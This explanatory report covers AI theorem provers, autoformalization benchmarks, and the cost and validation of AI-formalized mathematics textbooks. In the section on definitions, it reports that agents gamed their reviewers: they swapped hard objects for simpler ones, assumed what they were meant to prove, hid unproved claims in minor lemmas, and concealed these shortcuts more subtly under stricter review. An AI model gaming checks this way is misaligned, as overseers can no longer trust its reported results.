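The company Axiom entered its prover, AxiomProver, in the Putnam Competition of 6 December 2025. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that company staff received the problems from an official proctor after each session began. AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems in Lean by the end of the exam and the other four over the following days.

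Axiom also published the time for each problem, which ranged from 43 to 518 minutes. Two problems solved during the exam are listed at 270 and 354 minutes. A Putnam session lasts three hours, so these figures may be totals for work that ran in parallel. The longest proof has 2,054 lines, though Axiom's mathematicians say a person could sketch the argument in a couple of paragraphs. Axiom doesn't say who wrote the Lean statements.

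PutnamBench has a longer record because developers were using it before these contests. In the newest result, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that the company's system has solved every problem in the collection.

| Date | Prover | Solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 49 of 658 | Ren and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 331 of 657 | Chen and colleagues |
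| 22 December 2025 | Aleph Prover | 637 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |
| 6 January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 668 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |
| 25 August 2026 | Aleph Prover | 672 of 672 | Logical Intelligence |

In the August run, a proof took about six hours and cost $73.98 on average, and the most expensive cost $1,468.74. The whole collection therefore cost roughly $50,000. The vendor reported these figures itself, although Lean proofs are easier to check than most vendor claims. A stronger reason for caution is that solutions to old Putnam problems are public, so a model's training data may have included the informal arguments. That concern doesn't apply to AxiomProver's result, because nobody outside the competition had seen the problems.

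MiniF2F had become too easy even earlier, with Seed-Prover solving 99.6% of its test problems in July 2025. Seed-Prover solved only 30 of the 100 problems in CombiBench, a combinatorics collection whose problems often introduce new concepts. But it solved 81.8% of a set drawn from real formalization projects, which also have their own definitions. These scores are more than a year old, and they measured only how well a prover could use definitions that somebody else had written.

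### What a contest problem leaves out

As Axiom's staff put it, "Olympiad problems are closed: here's a statement, find a proof." A committee has already chosen the question, Mathlib defines most of the concepts, and there is nothing to model. A person usually translates the problem into Lean, and an expert validates the translation by reading a few lines.

The test holds choice, definitions, modelling, translation and validation constant, so it isolates search. When the score on nearly the same set of statements rises from 49 to 672, better search or more computing must be responsible. The $74 is the price of a proof for someone who already has the right statement, and we can't infer from it what the statement would have cost.

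*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) notes that contest organizers deliberately set problems that require no knowledge of particular papers, whereas research usually builds on many papers, which somebody would also have to formalize. Sang-il Oum of South Korea's Institute for Basic Science told Dong-A Ilbo that mathematicians can cite a known theorem, but AlphaProof has to prove it from scratch if it isn't already in Lean. Developers have started to work on research problems anyway, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) presents new results on open problems along with Lean files.

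Provers do write some definitions of their own. For one 2025 problem about functions f on the positive whole numbers, Aristotle introduced the set of primes p with f(p) > 1, which does not appear in the problem. If that set had been a poor choice, the proof attempt would have failed and the system would have tried something else. But a proof about the heating controller might succeed even if the specification defined "comfortable" badly.

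Search can also help validate formal statements. Aristotle also tries to disprove each goal, and when the Harmonic team ran it on chapters of a Lean textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao, it found counterexamples to four exercises that were false as written. *MechGeo* (2026) reports that its prover refuted two of the 14 geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, a newer collection of olympiad-style problems. Both were false because they lacked assumptions that rule out degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose three corners lie on a line.

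Such checks catch only errors that make a statement false, so "every prime greater than 3 is odd" would pass. People also still had to fix errors after they were found. In MechGeo's test on 43 historical IMO geometry problems, experts had to repair 14 of the statements before the system could prove faithful versions of all 43.

At the 2026 IMO, the best-publicized results were again separate from the Lean results. HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), citing a news agency, reported that two Chinese technology companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The organizers marked both companies' solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) traced reports of four more perfect scores, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and Moonshot AI, to an investor's experiment in which AI agents did the marking.

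Some formal systems now write the Lean statement as well as the proof. MechGeo formalized and proved Problem 2 of the 2026 contest directly from its informal text. This result is evidence about translation as well as search, but it covers only one problem, in a field with a small, standard vocabulary. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that also generates its own Lean statements. For the 2026 problems, its developers counted a solution as complete only if it passed both Lean's check and a judge's comparison of the original problem and informal solution with the Lean statement and proof. The judge rejected a result if the two versions differed in substance or if the formal version omitted part of the argument. The developers also asked a former IMO medallist to mark the solutions independently.

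## Benchmarks for translating mathematics into formal statements

Most of the provers described so far started from a formal statement that a person had written. Benchmarks for statement autoformalization test whether an AI system can write that statement. The system receives a theorem in ordinary mathematical English and has to state it in Lean, but doesn't have to prove it. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof and still checks that the statement is well formed. These benchmarks provide evidence about how well AI systems translate mathematics and, because the answers are difficult to mark, about how hard the translations are to validate.

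Marking is hard because one theorem can have several faithful formal versions that look quite different, while an unfaithful version can look fine. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, give an example from their test on university textbooks. The theorem is that any nonempty set G of real n × n matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. An AI agent translated it roughly like this:

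```lean
theorem contains_identity {n : ℕ} (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ))
    (nonempty : G.Nonempty)
    (products : ∀ A ∈ G, ∀ B ∈ G, A * B ∈ G)
    (inverses : ∀ A ∈ G, A⁻¹ ∈ G) : 1 ∈ G := sorry
```

Each line matches a phrase in the English sentence. But some matrices have no inverse, and Mathlib gives them the inverse 0 by convention, as it sets 0/0 to 0. If G contains only the zero matrix, it is closed under products and Mathlib's inverses but doesn't contain the identity (unless n is 0). The Lean theorem is therefore false, although the textbook's is true, because the translation omitted the assumption that every matrix in G is invertible.

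### Five ways to mark a translation

The easiest test to run is whether the statement compiles, meaning that Lean accepts it as well formed. This catches invented names and misused functions, which were very common in early models' output, but the matrix theorem passes. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared automatic scores with human ones across 65 combinations of model and method. The share of statements that compiled correlated at only 0.66 with the share that people judged correct.

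If a person has already written a reference translation, a program can measure how similar a new translation is to it. Researchers borrowed BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts shared words and phrases, but the developers of one benchmark found that it correlated poorly with correctness. BLEU can give a correct translation a low score because different words can express the same meaning, as in "P(n) holds for every n" and "there is no n for which P(n) fails". It can also give a wrong translation a high score, since a correct version of the matrix theorem could differ from the wrong one by a single added assumption.

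A better use of the reference is to have Lean try to prove each statement from the other. Differences in wording then don't matter, and the matrix theorem should fail, since nobody can derive a false statement from a true one. But any two true theorems are equivalent in this sense. Min, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory-Level Autoformalization* that an unrestricted prover could mark "1 + 1 = 2" as a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it could prove each without using the other. A stronger prover would make this problem worse.

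Poiroux and colleagues therefore allowed only a fixed set of simple proof steps. People agreed with 98.0% of the matches that the test reported, but it recognized only 48.3% of the translations that people had judged correct. The test is still a good way to compare systems, because its scores had a 0.97 correlation with human marks. Min and colleagues doubt that there is a right place to set the limit on proof steps. Their example is a theorem stating that the integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is positive. The integral equals 1/4, so a calculation shows that the theorem is equivalent to "1/4 > 0", but few people would call that a translation.

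Without a reference, a language model can compare the English with the Lean directly. Zhang and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, grade each compiling statement from 0 to 10, and accepted it if both gave at least 9. Gemini gave the matrix theorem 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, so it was rejected. Three human reviewers then marked 59 translations by Harmonic's Aristotle, and a majority of them agreed with the automatic verdict on 54. They confirmed 44 of the 46 acceptances, but judged that three of the seven compiling statements the models had rejected were good translations.

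All the other measures are still judged against human experts, but experts disagree too. The three reviewers scored the matrix theorem 10, 5 and 2. On the Aristotle sample, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases. In another part of the study, a majority of them also approved a translation that omitted the assumption a ≤ b, and a check in Lean confirmed that the statement was false without it.

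### Scores from 2022 to 2026

According to *SemantEq* (2026), early researchers tried neural machine translation before large language models made it practical to translate statements after seeing only a few examples. The best-known early result comes from *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), in which a model perfectly translated 25.3% of a sample of competition problems into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant.

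ProofNet, a collection of 371 exercises from undergraduate mathematics, became a standard test the following year. Published accuracy on it had reached only 16% to 19% when Poiroux and colleagues began their work. They raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, then one of the best models, from 31.0% to 45.1% by having it write 50 translations of each exercise, using Lean to discard those that didn't compile, and having a program pick the one most similar to the rest. The 50 translations often included a correct one, and the main difficulty was identifying it.

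Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful recent comparison, because they report both how often each system's statements compiled and how often the judges accepted them. Their test has 227 statements from textbooks on analysis, topology and algebra.

| System | Compiles | Accepted as faithful | Rejections confirmed as translation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
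| Gemini-2.5-Pro, one attempt | 28.6% | 27.3% | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.2 as an agent, with Lean's error messages and search | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

The third row shows the risk of relying on compiler feedback alone. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 only Lean's error messages, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203, but the number that the judges accepted rose only from 45 to 127. The accepted share of compiling statements fell from 83% to 63%. The agent kept repairing its statements until Lean accepted them, and some repairs changed the meaning.

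The models in the last two rows are both newer than GPT-5.2, and without any tools they beat the agent by about 25 percentage points. Their true rates may be even higher, because most of their rejections seem to be the judge's mistakes. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for these two models, and in nine cases it graded their translations of the same statement differently even though Lean could prove the two versions equivalent.

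The people who confirmed the agent's errors didn't review the other systems' output. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review it instead, so Opus helped review its own work. When tested on statements that people had marked, this review missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the statements that the judge accepted from the two newest models. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training.

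Zhang and colleagues also explain why an imperfect judge becomes less useful as translators improve. Let e be the share of a system's compiling statements that are wrong, f the share of correct statements that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong statements that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If f and m are both 10% and a system gets 30% of its statements wrong, 79% of the rejected statements are real errors. If the system gets only 1% wrong, 8% of them are. A person checking those rejections will spend nearly all of that time on false alarms, so cheaper translation doesn't by itself make validation cheaper.

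General ability seems to matter more for this task than training against a kernel. The judges accepted only 4.6% to 6.2% of statements from two models built for proving theorems in Lean, a lower share than for any general model. Min and colleagues report a similar result on a geometry benchmark, where a model specially trained to translate statements scored 0.0% and the general model it was built from scored 20.6%. This is some reason to expect general progress to make specifications cheaper, but only the translation part.

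### Errors in the reference translations

An equivalence test can be no better than its reference translations, and people make mistakes in those too. Poiroux and colleagues found errors in 118 of the 371 entries (31.8%) in the Lean 4 versions of ProofNet and released a corrected version called ProofNet#. Min and colleagues report that at least 58 errors in PutnamBench have been found and fixed since 2024. Aleph Prover's perfect score on PutnamBench suggests that no impossible problems remain, but some statements could still be easier than the originals.

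MiniF2F has been revised several times. For version 2, researchers compared the formal and informal statements by hand and repaired them. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 releases of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements in all. The checkers look for common pitfalls, such as division by a term that hasn't been shown to be nonzero. They raised 4,833 warnings and mechanically certified a fault for 398 of them, for instance with a counterexample. Half of the certified faults were unproved assumptions in a single collection. Two files of miniF2F's version 2 had eight certified faults each. Many statements appear in more than one release, so the totals aren't error rates.

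The ProofNet figures show that a machine can do little of this checking alone. The checkers certified five faults in the original collection, whereas people who read the Lean 4 versions found 118. The two audits didn't cover exactly the same files, but that explains little of such a large difference. Most misformalizations are neither false nor vacuous, and a reader can notice them only by knowing what the exercise was about.

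Language models can help with the reading. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 descriptions of common errors and tested it on 92 problems, many with known faults. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct. That could save an expert some work, though the expert still has to read everything the model flags. Newer models are probably better at this, as they are at translating.

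These errors change the scores developers report. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave two small provers 20 statements with certified faults, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Errors can also make a problem too easy, and the provers they tested scored lower on ProofNet# than on the original ProofNet. If a benchmark contains both kinds of error, readers can't detect them from its average score.

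### Why definitions are harder than statements

If a mistranslated theorem is false, a prover can refute it, as Aristotle did with four of Tao's exercises. A prover can't refute a bad definition, because definitions are neither true nor false. If someone defines a comfortable room as one below 100 °C, Lean will accept the definition, and every later theorem about comfort will rely on it.

Definitions also have consequences that may not become clear for months. When researchers first wrote ProofNet, Mathlib had no definition of a "perfect set", so they spelled the concept out. Mathlib later added its own definition, along with many useful facts about it. The two versions are interchangeable on paper, but in Lean somebody must prove that they are equivalent before using facts about one for the other.

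The benchmarks mostly don't require writing new definitions. Poiroux and colleagues built a harder test, RLM25, from 619 statements in six research-level formalization projects that had defined many of their own concepts. When GPT-4o saw only the English statement, 1.5% of its translations passed the equivalence test. When it also saw the earlier part of the project's file, without the proofs, 24.6% passed, or 31.6% with 50 attempts per statement. The equivalence test misses about half of all correct translations, so the true rates were higher, and current models would surely do better. But GPT-4o's sixteenfold gain from seeing the file came from definitions that people had already written.

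Min and colleagues argue from this dependence that researchers should aim to formalize whole theories instead of isolated statements. They describe a theory as a tower. In plane geometry, the bottom layer contains primitive notions, such as "point" and "on the same side of a line", and axioms about them. Next come definitions of angles and triangles, then notation and useful lemmas. The Pythagorean theorem is at the top because stating it requires the layers below. The best method they know of translates 71.4% of the statements at the top, but only after people have formalized everything underneath.

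They also answer the objection that translating one statement at a time already works. In 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI assistance to formalize a strong form of the prime number theorem in three weeks, whereas people had needed a year and a half for the ordinary version. Min and colleagues reply that the AI followed a detailed human plan that split the work into small lemmas, and that Mathlib already contained the underlying theory. This is a good reply about that project, but AI agents have since formalized whole textbooks with less human planning. When Min and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one benchmark devoted to definitions, which contained 86, and none for whole theories.

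The French company Mistral AI tests definitions and proofs together in FLTEval, a benchmark that uses proposed changes to a collaborative project formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. For each change, Mistral says, the model must complete all the proofs and correctly define any new concepts. The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks* reports that the company's Leanstral 1.5 solves every problem in miniF2F and 587 of the 672 in PutnamBench. On FLTEval it scored 28.9 with one attempt and 43.2 with eight, according to Mistral's figures as relayed by the website gmagazine. New definitions may partly explain the lower score, but so may the length of the proofs, and the combined score doesn't show how much each contributes.

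The best recent scores on comparable work are much higher. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) contains 341 theorems from advanced sources that go beyond what Mathlib covers. Human experts wrote each formal statement and the definitions it needed, and the AI had to supply the proof and any further theory. GPT-6 Astra completed 281 of the theorems on a budget of up to $200 each, and 73% of its solutions introduced new definitions. Current AI can therefore build definitions that a proof needs. But these were auxiliary definitions, like the set of primes that Aristotle introduced at the olympiad. The experts had already written the definitions that determine what each theorem means.

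An agent left things out when it had to define a textbook's own concepts. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* that their agent turned a definition of three related quantities into a definition of one.

### What a safety requirement has in common with a textbook theorem

Current models are good at translating a clearly written theorem when the library already contains its concepts, and such translation will probably soon be cheap. But a safety requirement may lack the clear wording, the library or the reference translation that the benchmarks depend on.

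Textbook authors write theorems so that trained readers will agree on what they mean. Even so, Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements because they were false as written or had lost their context. Some safety requirements, such as those of the heating controller's owner, haven't been written down at all. Others exist as careful text, but it is rarely self-contained. Min and colleagues give an example from a computer chip standard that requires certain signals to remain stable. The requirement starts one clock cycle later than the sentence suggests, and a reader learns this only from an accompanying diagram. They also describe American health privacy rules that run to hundreds of pages, where the clauses on patients, their representatives and minors modify one another and must be translated together.

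Library support depends on the field. A requirement about sorting has nearly as much support as a theorem. Min and colleagues found that the most comprehensive benchmark for the protocols that let computers coordinate held only 54 formalized proofs. Other fields may have no settled concepts to formalize. Patrick Shafto, who manages a DARPA programme on AI and mathematics, lists behavioural science as a field that is not amenable to formalization, because its theory is too limited to make clear what to formalize (Shafto, in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*).

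Hardware engineers already have mature tools that automatically check a chip design against a formal property. Min and colleagues write that the bottleneck in that field is formalizing the specification. They give no figures, but if they are right, automating the checking was not enough to make specifications cheap there.

A new system also has no reference translation, so its developers can't use an equivalence test and have to rely on language models and experts to judge the translation. In two audits by Zhang and colleagues, people confirmed about 96% of the statements that language-model judges had accepted. If a specification had 20 such statements and their errors were independent, the chance that all 20 were faithful would be about 40%. At 99.5% per statement, it would be 90%. Better translators may well reach that level on textbook mathematics, but somebody has to check a sample by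 hand to know whether they have reached it on the requirements of a hospital or a power grid.

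## Formalizing textbooks and research papers: reported scale and cost

In most translation benchmarks, the AI is given the definitions and translates one statement at a time. Formalizing a whole textbook is harder, because the AI has to write hundreds of definitions, state theorems in terms of them and prove the theorems. Several groups tried this in 2026. Their projects are evidence about search, translation and definitions, and about validation where people reviewed the results. They involve no modelling, because a mathematics textbook doesn't describe a physical system, and little choice, because the textbook's author has already decided what to prove.

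These are all case reports by the people who built the systems and often adjusted them during the project. They are good evidence of what AI can do with experts available to help, but weaker evidence of what the next project would cost.

### One agent and a topology textbook

The simplest set-up used a single coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) describes giving such an agent 241 pages of James Munkres's *Topology*, a standard textbook on the general theory of continuity. The agent ran mostly on ChatGPT 5.2 and wrote for Megalodon, a proof assistant so obscure that the model's training data can't have included much of it. The agent wrote some lines, ran Megalodon, read the error messages and tried again. Whenever it stopped, a script prompted it to reread its instructions and continue. Urban estimates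 that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

Between 21 November 2025 and 4 January 2026, the project produced about 160,000 lines. The agent wrote about 130,000 of them in the last two weeks, on a subscription that cost about $100 for those two weeks. By then it had proved many major theorems, but significant gaps remained elsewhere.

The hardest proof, of the Tietze extension theorem, took about 20 hours and 10,369 lines. The theorem is about extending a continuous function from part of a space to the whole. Munkres's proof sums an infinite series of functions, but the book doesn't introduce the theory of limits that the agent needed until eight sections later. The agent first tried to do without it by working out the first 12 terms of the series one by one, which produced about 6,000 lines that the final proof didn't need. It then built the missing theory and put it before the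 theorem. Human readers probably know enough about limits not to notice the gap, but in a proof assistant a concept must be defined before it can be used.

In 2014, Urban conservatively guessed that usable autoformalization was 25 years away. After this experiment, he wrote that autoformalization "may become quite easy and ubiquitous in 2026". He thought it quite possible that most reasonably written mathematics textbooks and papers would be formalized that year, though the method might run into limits.

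Urban and three colleagues then repeated the experiment in Isabelle, which has a much larger library and a tool that passes small proof steps to automatic provers. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports 85,472 lines after 24 active days, with 199 definitions and 806 results, all fully proved. AI models wrote all the code. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the definitions and theorem statements and proved the earlier chapters, and Claude Opus 4.6 then proved the rest.

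### The loop behind the larger projects

One agent takes weeks to work through a book, but *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.5, formalized a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in one week. The textbook covers algebraic combinatorics, which uses algebra to count things. The agents produced about 130,000 lines of Lean with 5,900 declarations (definitions, theorems and other named items), including all 340 definitions and theorems that the team had set as targets.

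The team borrowed its method from software companies, where many programmers work on the same code. An agent takes a small task, such as one missing proof, and works on its own copy of the project. Lean checks the agent's code and returns any errors. When the agent submits its work, two other agents review it. One compares the mathematics with the textbook, and the other checks the code quality. They can approve the work, send it back or reject it. The system adds approved work to the shared project if everything still compiles, and other agents can then build on it. Agents that get stuck leave notes in a shared list of problems, and "maintainer" agents try to solve them.

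Gloeckle and colleagues count 85 agents that drafted definitions and statements, 8,704 that worked on proofs, 6,467 maintainers and 6,797 mathematical reviewers. Maintainers and provers later rewrote many of the definitions, so the count of 85 understates the work that went into them. But the first draft of a whole book's concepts clearly took little of the computing, most of which went into proving things about those concepts and making the pieces fit together.

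*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied a more organized version of this loop to 26 open-access textbooks and sets of lecture notes, mostly with Claude Opus 4.6. One long-running agent reads the book and plans the tasks, so work on a theorem starts only after the definitions it needs are in place. Another agent studies failed attempts and writes advice for the next one. After each addition, three language-model judges score the affected statements on faithfulness, proof integrity and code quality. A statement must get at least 3 out of 5 on each.

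After about a week per book, the system had formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71%, in 483,918 lines. It didn't finish any of the books, as the team stopped work on each one when further successes became too expensive. In a separate test on one short book, the system reached 77% of its 39 targets within a fixed budget, but only 51% without the part that evaluates statements after each addition. Such automated checks therefore seem to help the system make progress as well as catch mistakes, though the test was small.

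Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, chose a book whose subject is closer to formal specification. It defines formal languages, rules of inference and algorithms that search for proofs. Some definitions appear only as diagrams, and some assumptions are stated once in the running text but apply to a whole section. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 first drew up a graph of the book's concepts and a plan for expressing each one in Lean. They then wrote the types, other definitions, theorem statements and proofs, in that order. The result has 4,076 declarations in more than 85,000 lines. The paper's introduction reports that 86% of the theorems and lemmas have complete proofs, but its description of the data gives the figure as 81 of 145 (56%).

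### What people did

In the Isabelle project, people sent Claude 129 messages by hand, 59 of them to correct it. Their most common complaint was that it kept calling automatic proof methods that ran for minutes without result. They also told it to stop wasting computing time and to stop picking the easy theorems. Judging by these categories, they were mostly managing the search for proofs. They reviewed the definitions separately.

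Gloeckle and colleagues changed the agents' instructions during the run, added new types of agent and restarted the system several times. When progress stalled, they had other agents report on what was blocking it. The researchers deliberately didn't study the proofs themselves. Rammal and colleagues intervened even less, sending no messages for some books and a few lines of general advice once a day for others.

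The logic project needed far more human work, about six person-months from experts who all co-wrote the paper and had graduate training in logic and programming languages. They gave feedback on more than 600 problems and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems themselves.

The models were about as capable as those in the other projects, so the difference must come from the book, the standard of review or both. Mathlib is less help with textbook logic than with textbook analysis, and logic textbooks leave more for the formalizer to infer. But Feng and colleagues were building a benchmark, so they had more reason to look for unfaithful definitions. The other teams might also have rewritten more if they had looked as closely.

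### What a line and a page cost

The table gives each project's reported size and cost. The page count for both topology projects is Urban's.

| Project | Proof assistant | Lines | Pages | Cost counted | Per line | Per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, last two weeks | Megalodon | 130,000 | 241 | $100, subscription | $0.0008 | $0.41 |
| Bryant and colleagues, Claude phase | Isabelle | 85,472 | 241 | $160, subscription | $0.002 | $0.66 |
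| The same work at list prices | Isabelle | 85,472 | 241 | $8,895 | $0.10 | $37 |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | Lean | 130,000 | 500 | about $100,000 | $0.77 | $200 |
| Rammal and colleagues, 26 books | Lean | 483,918 | about 4,090 | about $916,000 (estimate) | $1.89 | $224 |

The agents that formalized the combinatorics textbook read 83 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 561 million. They read so many because an agent takes about 55 turns on average, and the system resends the whole conversation at each turn. At full price the run would have cost $430,000, but AI companies charge about a tenth of the normal price for text they have kept from the previous turn. The team's logs don't record how often that happened, so the researchers estimated it by treating all the conversations as alike, which gave a total cost of about $100,000. That is about 77 cents for each of the 130,000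 lines, $200 for each of the 500 pages, or $300 for each of the 340 targets.

Rammal and colleagues don't report a total cost in dollars, but they do report that the 26 books used 183 billion tokens, weighted by typical prices. The combinatorics project's figures imply a price of $5 per million weighted tokens, and the Isabelle project's bill for Claude Opus 4.6 is consistent with that. At that price, the 26 books cost about $916,000, or $321 for each statement that passed.

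The costs in the table vary so widely partly because some teams paid far less than list price. The Isabelle team paid about $160 for work that would have cost $8,895 at list prices, 56 times as much. Urban also noticed this gap, and the longer version of his paper includes hourly readings of the list price of his agent's work, which rose by about $600 in two days. At that rate, his two weeks of work would have cost more than $4,000 at list prices. A $200 monthly subscription may therefore not cover a safety programme that verifies many systems.

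The columns also don't measure the same kind of output. Urban's cost per line looks better because his agent wrote thousands of lines it didn't need. A proof's length also depends heavily on the proof assistant and its library. Urysohn's metrization theorem, which is in Munkres, took 2,174 lines in Megalodon and 1,196 in the new Isabelle version. According to Bryant and colleagues, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson got Claude to prove it in 275 lines and about two and a half hours by using concepts already in Isabelle's library. His version would look expensive per line, although it is shorter and fits better with other people's work.

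Other differences affect the per-page figures. The Isabelle bill excludes the first phase, in which ChatGPT wrote the definitions. The 26-book figure includes money spent on statements that failed. Gloeckle and colleagues think they could have done the same work for a third to a tenth of the cost, because about half of their input tokens went to agents that hit technical problems and never finished. Rammal and colleagues estimate that their system is already cheaper per line than human experts, but say the experts' code is better.

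Comparisons within the 26 books avoid many of these problems, because the team, system, and prices were the same. The system formalized 175 of the 177 statements in a 92-page real analysis course for about $3,000 at the estimated rate, or $32 a page. It formalized only 74 of the 185 statements in a 161-page course on representations of Lie groups, an advanced branch of algebra, for about $227,000, or $1,400 a page. The average cost per formalized statement was about $17 in real analysis and $3,100 in the Lie groups course.

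Missing concepts probably explain much of this gap. Mathlib covers real analysis extensively, so the agents could use existing definitions. Rammal and colleagues report that the hardest statements often needed theory that was missing from Mathlib and that the book didn't develop in detail. Specifications for a hospital or a power grid would probably have the same problem. A forecast based on a well-covered subject could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, even if AI writes every definition.

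These prices also bear on Urban's forecast. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that most modern research depends on a shared body of 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At the 26-book average of about $35,000 each, attempting all of them would cost between $35 million and $350 million. A large AI company could afford that, so Urban was right that autoformalization was becoming much easier. But the 26 formalizations are incomplete and cover only a small fraction of textbooks.

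### Research papers

Research results require more code per page than textbooks. Math Inc. used its system to finish a formal proof of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, the system turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000 lines of Lean. That is 5,000 lines a page, compared with about 260 for the combinatorics textbook, probably because the proof had to include published theory that the library lacked. Human experts had set up the project and done the early work. Math Inc. hasn't disclosed how much computing it used, so the cost per page is unknown.

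The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 85 times longer, at about 17 million lines. It is strong evidence about proof search. It probably contains many new definitions, because a proof that long needs its own concepts. But nobody has to check those definitions for faithfulness, because the vetted one-line statement in Mathlib doesn't depend on them.

A formalized textbook is different because its definitions are part of the product. Someone using the Isabelle topology library needs to know that "open set" means the same thing there as in Munkres. A specification is like a textbook in this respect.

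### Where the definitions came from, and who checked them

The textbook projects are the strongest evidence so far that AI can create formal concepts in large numbers. Two years earlier, the best models had trouble translating single exercises. The Isabelle version of Munkres's chapters has 199 definitions, compared with 76 in the original, so the agents wrote many with no direct counterpart in the book. They also had to decide how to represent a topological space, and they chose a different method from the one in Isabelle's existing library without being told to.

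Still, the textbook authors had already done much of the conceptual work by choosing the concepts, wording them carefully and arranging them so that each mostly depends on earlier ones. Gloeckle and colleagues also picked a book that had complete proofs and needed little background beyond Mathlib. The agents did worse when a book was less explicit. The combinatorics textbook uses five pages, with examples and drawings, to describe the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging a table of numbers. The agents formalized it twice, and both versions were wrong. One ignored a condition about which entries must stay in place, and the other changed entries at the wrong end of a row.

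Proof search could only partly validate the definition. If a lemma was provable with a wrong version of the rule, agents proved it and moved on. If the lemma was false for that version, they found counterexamples and left notes for one another, but they couldn't work out how to fix the underlying problem.

Feng and colleagues describe a similar case in logic. One can prove that every object has some property by proving it for an object y, but only if nothing has been assumed about y. Without this restriction, one could assume that y is even and conclude that every number is even. The textbook states the restriction at the end of a long definition, and an agent left it out. Lean accepted the faulty rule, and the project's earlier checks missed the error. Much later, an agent kept failing to prove a theorem that depended on the rule and couldn't tell whether the proof was difficult or the definition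 was wrong. A human expert traced the failure to the missing condition.

Other errors did not visibly affect the proofs. A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, called open sets, that satisfies certain rules. The Isabelle definition omitted the requirement that the open sets lie inside X, so {1} can count as an open set in a space whose only point is 0. Bryant and colleagues found the mistake when they reviewed the code, and concluded that it had not made any proved theorem wrong. The loose definition is harmless in a theorem that begins "for every topology", because it still includes all the genuine topologies. But a theorem which concludes that something *is* a topology now proves less than a reader would think. In a safety specification, the property people care about is in the conclusion, so a loose definition of it weakens the guarantee.

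The same review found that some theorem statements had lost part of their content. One theorem about infinite products of spaces lacked the condition that distinguishes the product topology from the box topology. Another formal lemma had the right number but only restated a definition. The reviewers estimated that an expert could clean up the project in days rather than weeks, which is little work for a library of this size. But people first had to find the errors, and the paper doesn't report how long that took.

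Some of the agents' bad definitions made their own work easier. Rammal and colleagues report that agents sometimes replaced a difficult object, such as a manifold (a curved space of any dimension), with a much simpler one, which could spoil many later theorems. Agents also assumed what they were supposed to prove, or hid unproved claims in minor lemmas. When the reviewing agents became stricter, the writing agents hid these shortcuts more subtly. The team now gives all the agents a list of forbidden tricks. Tan's models similarly exploited weak specifications to get their work accepted more easily.

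People checked only a small part of all this for faithfulness:

| Project | Check of definitions and statements |
|---|---|
| Urban | ChatGPT assessed 30 major results, and Urban warns that it may be wrong |
| Bryant and colleagues | People reviewed three of seven chapters in detail (about 62% of the lines) and sampled the others |
| Gloeckle and colleagues | AI reviewers checked all changes, and the team spot-checked key items |
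| Rammal and colleagues | AI judges scored the statements, and outside mathematicians reviewed one book of 26 |
| Feng and colleagues | The project's own experts reviewed and rewrote definitions throughout |

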